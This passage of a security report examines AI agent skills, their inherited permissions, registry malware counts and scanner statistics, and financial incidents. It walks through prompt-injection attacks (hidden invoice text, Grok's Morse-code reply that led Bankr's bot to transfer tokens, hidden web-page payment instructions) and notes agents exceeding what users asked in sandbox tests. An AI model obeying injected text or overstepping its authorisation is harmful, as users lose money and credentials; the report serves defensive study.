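# AI agent skills that can move money or change the host system

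## What an agent skill is and whose permissions it uses

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with small programs, that an AI agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts several dozen products that now accept the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. A skill that goes wrong can do more harm if it can move money, or if it can change the computer or the agent itself so that something keeps running after the session ends. How far a skill can do either depends mostly on the agent that loads it.

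A chatbot only returns text, so tricking it usually produces little more than a false or offensive answer. An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, editing a file or calling an online service. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context (the text it works from), and the model chooses again. Coding agents do this on machines that hold credentials and access worth stealing. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) lists GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, single sign-on sessions and access to production data.

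### The folder and how an agent loads it

A skill needs only one file, SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* divides this file into frontmatter, which is a block of labelled fields, and instructions. The frontmatter must include a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. It can also include a licence, compatibility notes, free-form metadata and a list of pre-approved tools. The instructions follow the frontmatter and are written in ordinary prose, in any format the author likes. The skill's folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

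In an invented example, a bookkeeper at a small firm installs a skill called invoice-sorter on her laptop. Its description is "Files PDF invoices by supplier and month; use when the user asks to sort invoices." The instructions specify the folder to look in and the pattern for renaming files. A script extracts the supplier, date and total from each PDF, and a reference document lists the firm's regular suppliers.

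The agent reads a skill in stages. At startup it loads only each installed skill's name and description, about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill, into the system prompt, which is the standing text a model receives before the user's first message. When the bookkeeper types "file these invoices", the model compares her request with the descriptions, finds a match and reads the body of SKILL.md, which the standard recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the supplier list only if the task requires it. Finally it runs the script and receives only the output. Anthropic presents this staged loading, or "progressive disclosure", as a way to save context, since even a long program uses none if the model never reads its code.

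The saving also means that the model acts on the result of a program it has not read. As Li and colleagues observe, a script could do anything on the disk or the network and return a line that looks harmless. Skill authors also have some influence over which skills the model picks, since it chooses them by the descriptions the authors write. Once loaded, a skill's instructions remain after the request that called for them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they stay in the conversation across later turns, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, so the invoice instructions would still be there when the bookkeeper moved on to her email.

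### Where skills come from

Some people write their own skills, and many download them from a registry, a public site that hosts or indexes them. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an assistant that users run on their own machines. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, better known as skills.sh, lets users install a skill from a code repository with one command and supports more than a dozen agents. SkillsMP is the largest registry by its own count.

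These sites are growing so fast that any count of their skills needs a date. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites two crawls of one marketplace, which found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. In May 2026, Product Hunt's *ClawHub* page gave a count of more than 52,700 tools, including plugins. By June, ClawHub had over 64,000 skills and SkillsMP had over 1.6 million, according to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The SkillsMP figure probably overstates how many different skills exist, because authors copy skills freely between repositories. A study cited by Pandey and colleagues counted 238,180 unique skills across three platforms and GitHub up to March 2026.

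A programmer can also get a skill without choosing it. Claude Code loads skills from a particular subfolder of a software project, so a programmer who downloads someone else's project and marks it as trusted also gets its skills. Datadog Security Labs adds that a subfolder deep inside a large project can hold skills that load only when the agent starts work there. Someone who checks only the top level would miss them.

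### Inherited authority

Installing a skill means copying a folder to the place where the agent looks for skills. The skill gets no account or permissions of its own. According to Pandey and colleagues, installation gives the skill the standing to direct how the agent uses its existing privileges, but adds no new privileges to the session. This report uses "inherited authority" to mean the files, credentials, network access and commands that a skill can use because the agent can. Security researchers have long called this ambient authority.

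An agent can become a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. When a bookkeeper's agent opens a folder of bank statements, the operating system checks whether the bookkeeper's account has permission to open it, which it does. The system doesn't check whether the instruction came from the bookkeeper, a skill's author or a sentence inside a PDF.

For the invoice skill, the distance between need and inheritance looks like this, if the agent runs on the laptop under the bookkeeper's own account with no further restriction:

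| | What invoice-sorter needs | What it inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Files | One folder of invoices | Every file her account can open |
| Commands | One bundled script | Any command the agent can run |
| Network | None | The same internet access as any other program on the laptop |
| Credentials | None | Saved logins and keys within the agent's reach, including those for accounting or payment services |
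| Lasting changes | Renamed and moved invoices | Startup items, scheduled jobs and the agent's own instruction files, wherever her account can write |
| Time | A few minutes a month | Every session until someone removes the skill |

Let *A* be all the actions open to the agent and *D* the smaller set that a skill declares in its description and optional fields. The bookkeeper thinks she is approving *D*, but the skill can direct any action in *A*, including those in *A* \ *D* that she has not examined. Li and colleagues call this mismatch the consent gap. They stress that one approval carries over to future sessions, covers both reversible and irreversible actions, and survives later edits to the skill. The list of tools in the frontmatter does not help, since in Claude Code it removes confirmation prompts for the tools it names and leaves every other tool callable.

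This is the usual case on a personal computer, but some setups are more restrictive. Li and colleagues write that the agent will follow an active skill without asking the user to confirm each action, which seems too strong for an agent whose confirmation prompts are switched on. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user's permission settings still govern any tool that the skill did not pre-approve, so a skill inherits the agent's restrictions as well as its powers. Access also depends on where the agent runs. The same skill has full network access under Claude Code but none on Anthropic's API, where skills run inside a sealed container.

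### Malicious, altered and misled skills

A malicious skill is one that its author built to do harm. In February 2026 the security firm Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious, as reported in The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). Most had professional-looking documentation that listed a false "prerequisite", and users who installed it on a Mac got a program that steals passwords and other private data. Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub.

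Some malicious skills deceive the agent instead of the user, and whether the model notices depends too much on luck. Datadog Security Labs found a skill called Clawsights that offered a leaderboard of Claude Code users and, while uploading their statistics, also sent their GitHub access token. The researchers redirected the upload to their own domain and ran the skill. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the theft and refused. They then moved the theft into a Claude Code feature that runs commands while it prepares a skill's text, before the model sees any of it. The model refused again, but the token had already been sent. In later tests with Opus 4.7, Claude Code ran the redirected skill and did not flag the theft. Datadog cautions that this is an observation about one setup, but it still seems unwise to rely on the model's judgement alone.

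A harmless skill can also change after installation. Suppose invoice-sorter works well for six months, and then an attacker takes over its author's account and rewrites the instructions. Installation made a copy, so the new text reaches the laptop only when a person or an automatic process updates that copy. Li and colleagues find that approval attaches to the skill's identity and not to any version of its content, so the old approval then covers the new text. Claude Code picks up an edited SKILL.md without a restart. If the instructions have the agent fetch something from the web, such as an updated supplier list, whoever controls that address can change what the agent does without changing any file in the folder.

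Published accounts do not always distinguish legitimate skills that attackers altered from skills that attackers created. Li and colleagues write that a campaign in February 2026 "compromised" at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace. Guo and colleagues, citing the security group Antiy CERT, describe what looks like the same campaign but say the attackers uploaded 1,184 skills of their own. If so, the campaign did not alter any legitimate skills.

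Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. It can happen even if the skill was never malicious. For example, a stranger emails the firm an invoice containing text too faint for a person to notice, which tells any AI assistant to send the contents of the folder elsewhere. When the bookkeeper asks for her invoices to be filed, the agent reads the PDF, and the hidden text enters the same context as her request. Li and colleagues compare this with databases, where programmers solved a similar problem by sending the query and the values through separate channels, so that the database never runs a value as a command. A language model receives everything as one stream of text. Developers train models to resist such instructions, but Datadog Security Labs expects that no model will ever resist all of them.

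A skill that someone can turn to harm in this way, though its author meant well, is vulnerable and not malicious. Its design affects how vulnerable. If the script in invoice-sorter returns only a supplier, a date and a total, a hostile sender has little room to write in. If it returns the full text of each invoice, everything the sender wrote reaches the model. (Guo and colleagues use "prompt injection" more widely, to include hostile instructions that an author hides in SKILL.md itself. In the terms used here, that skill is malicious.)

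Reading a skill's folder before installation may expose a malicious skill, but it cannot expose later edits to the skill or invoices that arrive after installation. In each case, the authority that the skill inherits limits the damage.

### Compared with an ordinary software package

Guo and colleagues compare skills to the packages that programmers download from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code, and the comparison largely holds. They found a skill called math-calculator whose script, like a known malicious PyPI package, opened a connection that gave a remote attacker control of the computer. The two differed only in the address and the wrapping. A package that runs on the bookkeeper's laptop also has her files and network access, just as a skill does, so Anthropic's advice to treat a skill "like installing software" is sound but incomplete.

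A skill differs from a package because it includes prose instructions. Code determines what a package does, and a reviewer or scanner can read that code. What a skill does depends on how a model interprets the instructions, along with the user's request and whatever else is in context. The folder may contain no code for the harmful step, because the instructions can lead the agent to write the command itself. Guo and colleagues also describe attacks split between the instructions and a script. The instructions have the agent prepare a file that the script then uses, and neither part looks fully malicious alone. Package code runs when someone installs the package or a program calls it, while a skill starts when a model selects it because its description fits the task. The skill has the small advantage that the bookkeeper could read the instructions herself, though probably not the script.

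ChatGPT plugins, an earlier design that OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, avoided much of this. They ran on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations in a declared list, and were reviewed before publication. Li and colleagues attribute the plugins' short run to low adoption, because writing one took programming skill and a plugin could not express a long procedure. Skills fixed both problems by giving up the declared list of operations.

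The distinction between skills and packages is also becoming less clear in practice, because some packages now include skills. In August 2026, TanStack's *Agent Skills Registry* listed 523 npm packages containing a total of 1,676 skills. One of these packages, the official toolkit for the JavaScript library Redux, is downloaded about 141 million times a month.

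## How money access and system changes are defined and how common they are

Skills inherit the agent's authority, so nearly all of them could reach a user's bank login or startup items. Researchers therefore count only skills whose own text or code deals with money or changes the system. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) of Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, counted both kinds in *Technical Report*. In early February 2026, they scanned 3,984 skills, all or nearly all of them from ClawHub.

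### Snyk's two categories

The study's "Direct Money Access" category covers skills with direct access to financial accounts, trading platforms or payment systems, such as skills that operate cryptocurrency or analyse recurring payments. Its "Modifying System Services" category covers skills that prompt the agent to compromise the security or integrity of the user's machine, for example by editing startup scripts so that a program keeps running, weakening security settings or installing something like a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker).

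The study used mcp-scan, a scanner that Snyk now distributes as Agent Scan, which gives each finding a code. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* separates issues (E codes), which need fixing as soon as possible, from warnings (W codes), which only need watching. Money access (W009) and system modification (W013) are both warnings. The reference describes W009 as "direct financial execution", but the study's definition is broader and includes skills that only analyse recurring payments. The reference calls W013 "Compromise User Machine", which is a harsh name for a category that also includes ordinary server maintenance.

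Snyk rates both categories medium, the lowest of the study's three levels. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, medium flags mark exposure to risk, not malicious intent. An honest payment skill gets W009 because an attacker could exploit it. Invariant Labs describes one way this could happen, a "destructive toxic flow", which combines a tool that reads content from strangers with one that can do something irreversible, such as sending money. If the bookkeeper has one skill that reads web pages and another that pays suppliers, a prompt injection on a web page could lead her agent to make a payment, even though neither skill's author meant any harm.

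The scanner flags skills by combining pattern-matching rules with language models that classify skills. The researchers then manually reviewed some of the flagged skills and confirmed that 76 were malicious.

### How often each flag appears

| | ClawHub (all) | skills.sh (100 most used) | Confirmed malicious (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money access, W009 | 8.7% | 2% | 10% |
| System changes, W013 | 7.6% | 3% | 39.5% |

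On ClawHub, these rates correspond to roughly 347 skills with a money flag and 303 with a system flag. Among the confirmed malicious skills, the counts are about 8 and 30. The skills.sh rates are based on only two and three skills, too few to show which kind of access is more common there. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution that the two registries are hard to compare because the skills.sh data cover only that site's most popular skills.

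Snyk (2026) published a shorter account for the public on the same day. Its headline wrongly reports 1,467 malicious payloads and prompt injection in 36% of skills. The study found security issues of any severity in 1,467 skills (36.8%), a count that would include an honest payment skill. It confirmed only 76 malicious payloads and detected prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills. The public account's table of rates also omits system changes, so the 39.5% figure appears only in the technical report.

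### How far each flag predicts malice

A skill drawn at random from the study has a 76 in 3,984 chance of being one of the confirmed malicious ones, or about 1.9%. Bayes' rule gives the chance for a skill that has a particular flag:

P(malicious | flag) = P(flag | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(flag)

The estimate is 0.10 × 0.019 / 0.087, or about 2.2%, for money access and 0.395 × 0.019 / 0.076, or about 9.9%, for system changes. A money flag therefore barely raises the estimate from 1.9%, while a system flag raises it about fivefold. The same calculation gives a higher result for each of the study's other seven categories, so money access is the weakest sign of malice that the scanner looks for. About nine in ten skills with a system flag are not among the confirmed cases.

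The system flag, W013, does better partly because Snyk's definition lists installing a backdoor as an example, so a skill that installs malware can qualify for that reason alone. Snyk gives the example of a skill that posed as ClawHub's command-line tool and demanded a false "prerequisite". The scanner reported that prerequisite as a prompt injection, a suspicious download, malicious code and a change to the machine's state. All 76 confirmed malicious skills had triggered the flags for malicious code and suspicious downloads, so a reviewer who had seen those flags would learn little more from W013.

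The count of 76 is a minimum, because the researchers did not have time to review every flagged skill. Some of the other 273 or so skills with a system flag may also be malicious. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of 31,132 skills, reports high-severity signs of malicious intent in 5.2% of them. If 5.2% of the skills in Snyk's study were malicious, and the unconfirmed ones triggered each flag as often as the confirmed ones did, a skill with a money flag would have about a 6% chance of being malicious, and a skill with a system flag about 27%. Both figures are much higher than those based on confirmed skills alone, but the money flag would still be nearly useless for telling malicious skills from honest ones, because 6% is close to the overall rate of 5.2%.

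The 39.5% figure has other problems. The 76 malicious skills include only those the scanner caught, so the true share of malicious skills that change the system may be lower. The researchers also counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name or author, and they found that one party had generated more than 40 skills on the same pattern. If many of those are among the 76, that pattern could account for much of the result. The money figure is based on about eight skills, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 19% before allowing for copies.

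Snyk also has a commercial interest in the findings. Its public account announces that the scanner now supports skills and recommends several of the company's paid products. It would be better if someone without a product to sell had repeated the counts, but Snyk's interest isn't a reason to dismiss them.

### Hard cases

skills.sh publishes short audits of individual skills by Snyk and other security firms. Some of the money flags are clearly right. Snyk's *payments* (2026) gives W009 to a skill for the payment processor Stripe because its code starts payments and subscriptions. That skill can move money wherever the agent has a working Stripe key.

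A skill that reads bank records but cannot pay anyone is harder to classify. Snyk's *bank-sync* (2026) assigns W009 to a skill that imports transactions through Plaid, a service that connects apps to bank accounts, though it acknowledges that the skill does not focus on making payments. Snyk's *plaid* (2026) also assigns W009 to a tool whose examples only read balances and transactions, because Plaid is on the scanner's list of banking services. This report defines "direct money access" as a built-in ability to pay, transfer, trade or operate a financial account, and neither skill clearly has it. There is still some reason to flag them, since both handle access tokens, and what a thief could do with a stolen token depends on the token's permissions, not the skill's functions.

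ClawHub's *plaid*, an audit of a similar Plaid skill, finds that the skill's sensitive access fits its stated purpose and finds no evidence of hidden or malicious behaviour. This is compatible with a W009 flag, because a skill can work as described and still expose the user's finances.

Auditors disagree about a skill for YNAB, a budgeting app. Snyk's *ynab* (2026) gives it W009 because it can create transactions, although these are budget entries and the audit identifies no way to send a payment. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *ynab* (2026) passed the skill as safe on the same day, but warned of prompt injection through payee names and transaction memos. This warning seems more useful than W009 for a skill that reads budgets, since a false budget entry does little harm by itself.

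The scanner can also flag a skill that only discusses money. Snyk's *security-review* (2026) gives W009 to a code review guide because one section explains how to check transactions on the Solana blockchain. The guide warns against signing transactions blindly. These audits date from March and April, after the main study, and they cannot show how many of ClawHub's roughly 347 money flags belong to skills like these. But if the scanner applied the category as broadly in February, fewer than 8.7% of ClawHub's skills can move money.

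W009 misses some skills that can cost the user money. For example, a skill that offers to tidy a downloads folder might include a script that also sends an attacker the file holding the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker can then empty the wallet from another computer. Because the skill has no payment function, it belongs not under W009 but under E006, the code for malicious patterns such as sending private data out of the machine. The 10% figure is therefore not the share of malicious skills that steal money or try to. Some skills that steal money may also trigger W009 because of what they pretend to be, since the malicious skills that Snyk lists include two that posed as tools for the trading platforms Polymarket and Bybit.

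W013 has a similar problem with server administration. Snyk's *frappe-agent-migrator* (2026) flags a migration skill because it restores backups, migrates data, and stops and restarts services with administrator rights. An administrator who installs a migration skill presumably wants all of this. Here, a system modification means a lasting change to the host's services, startup items, accounts or security settings. Adding a startup item counts because it leaves something new running after the skill is gone, but restarting a service does not.

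A skill that meets that definition can also be protective. Snyk's *ai-coding-agent-guardrails* (2026) assigns W013 to scripts that create user accounts, change file permissions and set firewall rules, all as guardrails for coding agents. An attacker could use the same operations to weaken a machine.

Legitimate skills that can move money or change the host system are probably common. In *Agent Skills*, Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026) sorted 40,285 listings from skills.sh into 20 sub-categories. The largest, at 24%, was infrastructure, which covers work such as setting up environments and deploying software. They judged most skills to be low risk but found that a non-trivial share could change the state of a system. None of the sub-categories is for finance.

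### Wide reach without malice

The server skill and the guardrail scripts are safe or dangerous depending on what the user asked for. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) made this distinction in *OpenSkillRisk*, a benchmark of 263 risky skills from public registries. They classed 139 as malicious in any circumstances. The other 124 can work safely when the user has clearly authorised a limited task, but become dangerous when the request is vague or the agent lets the skill do more than the user asked. They gave each skill a harmless user request and ran it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with 13 models and three agent programs. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI. Skills whose risk depends on context were among the hardest for agents to handle safely.

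Pandey and colleagues measured how often skills combine wide reach with malice. They scanned 6,309 listings from SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August 2026, excluding the most popular skills and the unused ones. A model read every file and scored each skill for malicious intent and, separately, for exposure, meaning how much harm its reach could allow. They then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, and a second model assessed the recorded activity for most of them.

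| | Low or medium exposure | High or critical exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Judged benign | 4,665 | 1,306 |
| Judged suspicious or malicious | 23 | 315 |

About 19% of the skills with high or critical exposure were judged suspicious or malicious, compared with 0.5% of the rest. Such exposure is therefore a sign of malice, as W013 is in Snyk's data. But the other 1,306 skills with high or critical exposure appeared benign, and a registry that screens only for malice would let them all through.

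Some of those 1,306 might be malicious skills that the scanner misjudged. To check, reviewers read in full 140 randomly chosen skills classified as benign and found no missed threats, which puts the miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. But a random sample of that size would include only about 31 skills with high or critical exposure, so it is weaker evidence about that group, which matters most here.

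Seven in ten skills had at least one elevated capability, such as access to credentials or the network. Half showed evidence that they could run shell commands, which can reach most other things on a computer, including startup items. Users would learn little of this from the skills' own declarations. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable frontmatter listed any pre-approved tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. The share of skills carrying risk rose with downloads on ClawHub and with stars on SkillsMP, so Snyk's low rates for the skills.sh top 100 may not hold for popular skills elsewhere.

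The study's figures for lasting changes are rough. The scan flagged a persistence mechanism in 46 skills, or 0.7%, which Pandey and colleagues treat as a minimum. In the sandbox, programs that change privileges or the system ran with 617 skills, or 9.8%. This is close to Snyk's 7.6% but measures something different. The sandbox figure may be too high, because most skills ran only once, with no comparison run to show what the agent would have done without the skill. It also misses cases such as one group of skills whose setup script makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. The script never ran because no other file in those skills referred to it.

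Like Snyk, the researchers have a stake in the results. Three of the five work at Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. The study has no separate class for money access, so it can't be used to check Snyk's 8.7% figure.

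## What a skill with financial access can do

Snyk's scanner gives the same money flag to skills that read bank transactions and skills that start payments, although a compromised payment skill can do far more harm. The amount of harm depends less on the skill than on the credentials the agent holds.

### Five levels of financial access

The table ranks five common kinds of access by the most that an attacker could take directly.

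| Access | What an attacker gains | Largest direct loss | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading balances and transactions | Knowledge of what the user has, whom she pays and when | None | She can end the access but can't take back the information |
| A capped card or payment token | Purchases up to the cap | The cap, each time it renews | Often, if she disputes the charge in time |
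| An exchange key that can trade but not withdraw | Control over what the account buys and sells | Most of the account | Rarely |
| An exchange key that can withdraw | The power to send the balance to any address the exchange allows | The whole account | Only if the exchange stops the withdrawal, or someone later returns or freezes the money |
| A wallet's private key | Full control of the wallet | Everything in it, and whatever arrives later | Only if someone returns or freezes the money |

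A skill with read-only access to financial data can't move money itself, but it can help an attacker steal it. Suppose a bookkeeper's agent can read her firm's bank transactions, and a malicious skill copies them to an attacker. The attacker learns that the firm pays one supplier about $8,000 at the end of each month, and can send a convincing invoice in that supplier's name with new bank details.

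If neither the agent nor a skill can raise a card's spending cap, the most the cardholder can lose is the cap multiplied by the number of periods before anyone notices the charges. With a cap of $200 a month, that is $1,200 if nobody reads the statements for six months. A payment token, which stands in for the card number and may work only with one merchant or up to one amount, carries a similar risk. Cardholders can usually dispute a fraudulent charge, though a bank might hesitate if the cardholder gave the card to the agent that made the purchase.

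A trading key without withdrawal rights ranks as a higher risk than a card because it usually has no cap and an attacker can still extract money by making the account trade badly, even though the key can't send money out of the account. The attacker buys a thinly traded token, offers it for sale at several times its normal price and has the victim's account buy it. If the account spends *V* dollars at *k* times the fair price, it receives tokens worth *V*/*k*, so it loses *V*(1 − 1/*k*). An account that spends $10,000 at five times the fair price loses $8,000, and most of that goes to the attacker. An exchange might cancel trades it recognises as manipulation, but users can't rely on this.

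A skill with an exchange API key that allows withdrawals can send cryptocurrency out of the account directly. The exchange still processes each withdrawal, so it can delay an unusual one, and the user can cancel the key. Once the exchange has sent the cryptocurrency, it can't reverse the transfer.

With a private key, a skill can move funds without going through an exchange. The key is a secret number used to sign transfers, and the network accepts any transfer with a valid signature. Many wallets derive their keys from a recovery phrase, which is a list of ordinary words. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* explains that anyone who has the words can spend from the accounts without touching the owner's device. One phrase can generate many accounts, so a stolen text file containing it may expose all of them. Because a stolen key can't be changed like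 a password, the owner has to create a new wallet and move any remaining funds there before the thief takes them.

The ranking covers the share of the money at risk, and the amount depends on the balance. A private key to a wallet that holds $20 is less dangerous than a card with a $200 cap. Because skills inherit the agent's authority, the risk depends on the most powerful credential the agent can reach, even if the skill's stated purpose doesn't require it. If the bookkeeper installs a skill that only reads balances, and a file on her laptop contains a wallet's recovery phrase, a malicious update to that skill could empty the wallet.

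### Stolen credentials

The attackers behind the ClawHub campaigns of early 2026 wanted credentials of this kind. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes two waves, one of 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January, and a much larger one published between 31 January and 2 February. The post gives 386 as both the size of the second wave and the overall total. It seems more likely to be the total, because a breakdown that includes authors from the first wave adds up to 386. The post classifies at least one of the 386 as not malicious. Koi's audit, which found 341 malicious skills, probably covers much of the same campaign, so the two counts should not be added.

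Many of the skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools. A typical one had 500 to 700 lines of documentation about trading and falsely listed an "authentication tool" that stole data as a prerequisite. OpenSourceMalware analyzed the tool's Mac version and concluded that it probably looks for exchange keys, wallet files, data from browser wallet extensions, and recovery phrases saved in files. It also looks for saved passwords and the keys developers use to log in to servers.

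Disguising a malicious skill as a cryptocurrency tool helps attackers reach people who have cryptocurrency to steal. Someone who wants an agent to trade on the exchange Bybit, for example, probably has a Bybit key on their computer. But only about half of the copies that OpenSourceMalware lists for the busiest account had a cryptocurrency theme. The rest posed as YouTube tools, software updaters and other utilities. Imitations of ClawHub's own tool had more than 3,000 downloads, while imitations of tools for Polymarket, a prediction market, had more than 500. The list has no download figures for several of the wallet themes, so it can't show which disguise worked best.

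Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a cluster of Polymarket-themed skills that sent cryptocurrency private keys to the attacker through the messaging service Telegram. A thief can use stolen keys from another computer, where limits on the agent's spending don't apply.

ESET, another security company, found a weather skill that got forecasts from a free service while a hidden program collected login tokens and API keys (codes that give software access to an online service) and sent them to an attacker. A user who avoided finance-themed skills would still have been at risk.

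ClawHub responded to the early campaigns by screening skills automatically. Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Three delivered malware. Two of these claimed to be assistants for TradingView, a charting service, and led to a program that steals data from Macs. The third claimed to connect the agent to services such as Reddit and Spotify, and its malware came from the same server the January skills used. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

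### Misuse of authority that the user granted

The remaining two skills in Unit 42's group, money-radar and letssendit, made money for their authors without stealing credentials. They relied on what users already allowed their agents to do.

Money-radar offered to compare banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time the skill ran, its instructions had the agent download a list of about 60 products from an outside website and recommend them through referral links. The publisher could change the list without modifying the installed skill, for example to promote whichever company paid the highest commission.

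This is the mildest of the abuses. Comparison websites commonly earn commissions too, and money-radar's instructions stated that the links included referral tracking, so anyone who read the file could have known. The skill also could not make payments. Unit 42 treats it as malicious partly because the website had appeared in earlier campaigns that tricked people into pasting harmful text. The user loses the difference between the product the agent recommended and the best one available. That might be a few dollars on a money transfer, or a whole deposit if the publisher later added a fraudulent exchange to the list. Neither would look like theft on a bank statement, because the user would have chosen to pay.

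Letssendit required an agent that could spend from a wallet. Its instructions had each agent send SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, to the operator's wallet to launch a new token called SENDIT. According to Unit 42, the operator would buy SENDIT at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. The token then went on public sale, and outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. The operator could sell to those buyers as the price rose.

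Buying first is valuable because the launch site sets the price with a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy. In a simplified version, the price is proportional to the number of tokens sold. If the operator pays $100 for the first batch, later buyers pay $300 for a batch of the same size. The operator can then sell the first batch back for $300, making a $200 profit at the expense of the later buyers, whose tokens are now worth $100. Real curves have other shapes, and fees reduce the profit, but the first buyer still has the advantage.

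Unit 42 doesn't say how much SOL the agents sent or how many agents took part. Some users may have installed letssendit to speculate on a new token. They would have agreed to send the money, but probably not to give the operator a head start. Because blockchain transfers are final, these users would have to rely on the operator to pay them back.

ESET reports a smaller case involving Skillpay, a billing service that lets developers charge for each use of a skill. One developer published a skill that charged users but only displayed the message "Feature under implementation". This could be fraud or a product released before it was finished, and ESET lists it among its "gray areas". Charging per use is riskier with an agent than with a person, because an agent that gets an unhelpful result may try again and be charged again.

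CreditClawAI, another of ESET's examples, gives an agent a credit card with a spending allowance. ESET warns that the skill's author could change it at any time and redirect purchases to themselves, but reports no case of this. The allowance would limit any loss, which is a good reason to prefer this design to giving the agent a wallet key.

ESET also describes a skill that rates video quality with Gemini, Google's AI model. The skill reads the user's Gemini API key from the computer, and a later version could secretly send that key to someone else. If the service charges for use, anyone with the key can run up a bill on the owner's account, with no cap unless someone has set one.

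### Payment agents that obey outside text

An attacker can also manipulate what an agent reads without changing its software. Bankr, a cryptocurrency trading service, carries out requests that users write in ordinary language. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok, an xAI chatbot that answers questions publicly on X, had one of these wallets through its account.

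In the first of two incidents in May 2026, an attacker got Grok to give Bankr an order. The Insider reports that the attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded and repeated in a public reply. The decoded text was an instruction for Bankr's bot to transfer tokens. The bot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB to an unauthorized wallet. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that the attacker didn't need a private key. Both systems did roughly what they were supposed to do, since Grok translated a message and Bankr carried out a request from the right account.

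Grok's wallet could make the transfer because it held a Bankr membership token that unlocked wider transfer rights. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* report that the attacker had sent the token as a gift. The Insider says only that the attacker found the token in the wallet beforehand. If it was a gift, a stranger could expand the agent's transfer rights without asking anyone.

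BeInCrypto values the stolen tokens at roughly $150,000, while The Insider and the AI Incident Database put them at about $200,000. A Bankr developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that DRB holders would discuss the rest, which the attacker might keep as an informal reward for finding the flaw. On these figures, about $30,000 to $40,000 was still missing. Recovering 80% is unusually good for stolen cryptocurrency, but it depended on people negotiating after the transfer.

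An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent prompt injection, but the developers did not carry that protection over to the latest version. After the theft, they blocked commands from Grok's replies again.

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It suspended transactions and promised to reimburse all losses. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, and The Merkle (2026) presents this as the likely cause. But in the post that The Merkle reproduces, Yu takes the explanation from a reply by Bankr's X account. That account posts the bot's answers as well as company announcements, so the explanation may be only a language model's guess.

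Other details suggest that someone stole the wallets' private keys. Austen Allred, one of the victims, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account, according to Bitcoinist (2026). Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware. AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026) adds that the attacker might already have had the keys or recovery phrases. A new wallet protects against a stolen key but does little to stop a bot from following an attacker's instructions. Grok's account controlled only Grok's wallet, so it's unclear how an instruction in Grok's reply could have emptied Allred's.

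None of this proves that someone stole the keys, since Bankr may have recommended new wallets as a precaution. But if someone did, the incident was credential theft and may not have involved prompt injection.

Reports also disagree about the amount. AMBCrypto says the victims lost $150,000, and The Merkle estimates at least $170,000. Bitcoinist reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet and that nobody had confirmed the total. If one wallet did lose that much, AMBCrypto's total would mean that the other 13 lost almost nothing. Yu also identified three addresses linked to the attacker that held $440,000 altogether, but some of that money could have come from elsewhere.

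*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, tested whether agents would follow a web page's instructions to pay a scammer. Zscaler had found a fraudulent site posing as documentation for a Python library. The site contained instructions, hidden from human visitors, for agents to fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. It accepted payment by card or as about 0.0012 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and the ether option produced a fake licence key. Human visitors also saw a payment request, so the scam could work on them too.

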